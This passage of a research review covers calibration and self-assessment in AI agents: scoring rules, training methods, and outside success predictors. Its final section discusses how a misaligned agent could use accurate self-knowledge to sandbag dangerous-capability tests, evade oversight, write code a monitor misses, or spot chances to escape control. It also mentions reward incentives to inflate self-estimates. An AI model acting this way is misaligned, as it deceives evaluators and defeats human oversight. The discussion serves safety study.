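The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of being right. That reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model still has a reason to give its best answer. If an agent has a 60% chance of fixing a bug, it gets an average reward of 0.36 by reporting 60% and 0.27 by reporting 90%.

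The reward for being right is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, the honest agent loses 0.24 per bug, while an agent that deliberately writes a useless fix and states 0% loses nothing. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same problem even when a right answer earns 1, because its penalty has no upper limit. The honest attempt at this bug would then average about −0.07, still worse than the 0 from deliberate failure.

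Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their reward. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA questions and from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths, and accuracy stayed within a percentage point. AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

Some of that gain may not come from self-knowledge. For two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, Damani and colleagues had removed at least one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. A model could learn to lower its confidence whenever a needed paragraph was missing, as any careful reader could.

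The grades don't go out of date in this method, because the software grades each answer as the model gives it during training. Damani and colleagues suggest that training against a target that keeps changing may be one reason the skill partly carried over to other tasks. On six unfamiliar question sets, ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still a large error.

They also trained a second model of the same size to judge the ordinarily trained model's answers. On maths, this outside judge ranked answers better than the model that judged itself (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). On the unfamiliar tasks after HotpotQA training, the self-judging model did better, with 0.68 against at most 0.60 for the outside judge.

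### Training on whole runs

An agent can state its confidence at every step, but the outcome is known only when the run ends. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* uses that outcome to score the confidence the agent stated at each step. With Qwen2.5-7B doing household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, four versions of this reward reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent's task success rate stayed at about 20%.

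Much of the improvement came from the agent lowering its confidence across the board. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054.

The agent did get better at ranking. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mostly because the agent recognised sooner which tasks it would fail. It was no better than before at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. In TextWorld, a set of text games, the same training improved this skill, but only in the first few steps. A developer could use such an agent's confidence to decide which jobs to give it, but would have little basis for stopping one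 attempt and starting another.

*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, by Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), uses completed runs to teach an agent to estimate its progress. In a preliminary test on the shopping tasks of WebShop, just asking for a progress estimate before each action lowered the success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent put its progress at 80% because it mistook an available colour for one it had already selected.

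Ma and colleagues then showed each model examples from finished runs, in which the same model had estimated its progress after learning the outcome. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. Success was 57.8% and 45.3% when the examples had random progress figures, so a fair part of the gain came from seeing the runs, regardless of the progress estimates.

Their training method builds on these hindsight estimates. The agent estimates its progress as it works, then learns how the run ended and estimates the progress at each step again. It earns rewards for completing the task, for steps at which the hindsight estimate rose, and for live estimates that agreed with the later ones. On WebShop, the average success rate was higher than with a similar progress prompt and ordinary rewards:

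| Model | Progress prompt, ordinary rewards | With hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7% | 80.5% |

The hindsight training began with a warm-up in which the agents copied reflections written by DeepSeek-V4. When agents got ordinary rewards after the warm-up, their best results were 5 to 7 points below those of the full method, so the progress rewards seem to help.

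It is much less clear that the agents learned to assess themselves. For the 3B model, progress estimates averaged 32 points higher in successful runs than in failed ones, compared with 1 point without the method. But the agent made the estimates behind the 32-point gap after learning the outcome, so they don't measure foresight. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that progress has no objective true value, so nobody can check the calibration of these estimates as they could for a probability of success. The estimates also supply part of the agent's reward, which gives it some incentive to inflate them, although it has to reconcile them with the known result.

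### Predictors that read the whole run

An outside predictor can estimate an agent's chance of success without changing the model. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built one that uses the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, from the first step to the last, without reading the words themselves. Software condenses these probabilities into 48 numbers that describe how confidence changed between steps, how steady it was within a step, how the run began and ended, and how long the run was. A logistic regression fitted to runs with known outcomes turns these numbers into a probability of success.

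Zhang and colleagues tested the predictor, called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), on agents running GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and four open models, all now well behind the best. These results compare its simpler version, which keeps only the most useful of the 48 numbers, with the agent's stated confidence:

| Questions | ECE: stated | ECE: HTC | AUROC: stated | AUROC: HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
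| GPQA (hard science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The last row has the largest fall in ECE but the smallest gain in ranking. On HLE, the predictor seems to have learned mainly that the agent seldom succeeds, which the developer could find by counting successes. The gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are more useful.

The predictor needs labelled runs, which are expensive. Zhang and colleagues compared it with more complex predictors on 100 to 400 runs from SimpleQA and found it more accurate and much steadier. Their labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so the predictor may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. The shop could use results from its test suite as labels instead. The shop would also need a model whose provider reveals token probabilities.

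A predictor fitted to labels from one kind of task may not work well on another. One fitted to the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE, compared with 0.031 for one fitted to HLE itself. It ranked the runs equally well (AUROC 0.645 and 0.644) and was wrong only about how often they succeed, which recalibration on a modest number of HLE results could largely correct. Recalibration wouldn't be enough where the ranking also gets worse, as it did when Zhang and colleagues moved a predictor from SimpleQA to GPQA and AUROC dropped from 0.706 to 0.629.

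They also fitted a general predictor to seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of harder tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a predictor fitted to GAIA, but its ranking was worse. Its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%.

With open models, a predictor can also use activations. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested this on agents that worked in a command line, a database or a Python interpreter for up to ten turns. Its probe predicts success from the average of the model's activations at the end of each action. The probe ranked runs better than HTC in eight of nine combinations of model and task, with an average AUROC of 0.76 against 0.70. It also needs labelled runs, and the three models tested had only 7 to 14 billion parameters.

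The probe's success doesn't prove that the agents had a private signal, because activations also reflect how hard a task looks, which another model could judge from the transcript. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested how well two models predicted whether their own and each other's answers were right, and neither had an advantage in judging itself. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were right. A general predictor trained on the past results of several models had an ECE of 0.02 or less.

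Yang and colleagues found a small sign of knowledge specific to one model. They tested their trained Qwen models on 722 programming problems and used another open model, OLMoE, to measure how hard each problem was in general. After they corrected for OLMoE's success rate, the Qwen models' choices still correlated with their own success rates at 0.22 to 0.32. But OLMoE comes from a different family, so the choices might reflect what is hard for Qwen models in general. Comparing each model with a nearly identical one, as Song and colleagues did for grammar, would be a stricter test.

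An outside predictor is easier for the shop to try, since it can't damage the agent's coding. But the predictor gives its estimate only after the work is done, so it can help the shop decide which fixes need review but not which bugs to assign.

### Why better self-assessment could also increase risk

An agent that can accurately assess its limits is safer to delegate to, because it can decline a task or ask for help when failure would have serious consequences. Barkan and colleagues note that the same ability would help someone who misuses an agent. If a failed cyberattack can lead to detection, an agent that can predict which attempts will fail is more dangerous than an equally skilled one that can't.

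A similar argument applies to a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an agent might try to evade oversight or acquire resources, and a failed attempt could expose it. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. To reach a particular score, it has to know which questions it would get right. An overconfident agent overestimates how many it can answer correctly, so it scores below its target. Barkan and colleagues think the models they tested would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

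They conclude that poor self-knowledge limits some of these risks for now, but warn that calibration could improve rapidly. The training results support this warning for familiar tasks, where changing the reward removed most of a small model's calibration error. Some error remained on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that an agent's calibration would be harder to improve in new situations. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the models already made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, so more accurate estimates would probably lead to better decisions, whatever the agent's goal.

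Refusing to train agents in self-assessment would be a weak safeguard, since anyone with a record of an agent's results can recalibrate its estimates. But developers have some choice about who receives the better estimates. The shop's software could run an outside predictor after each fix and send doubtful fixes to a person, without putting the prediction in the agent's context. This would keep much of the benefit for delegation without teaching the agent when it is likely to succeed.

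Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments on tasks that test dangerous abilities, such as writing harmful code that a monitor fails to detect. The results would show whether an agent can recognise a real opportunity to escape control, which its forecasts on ordinary coding tasks can't establish.
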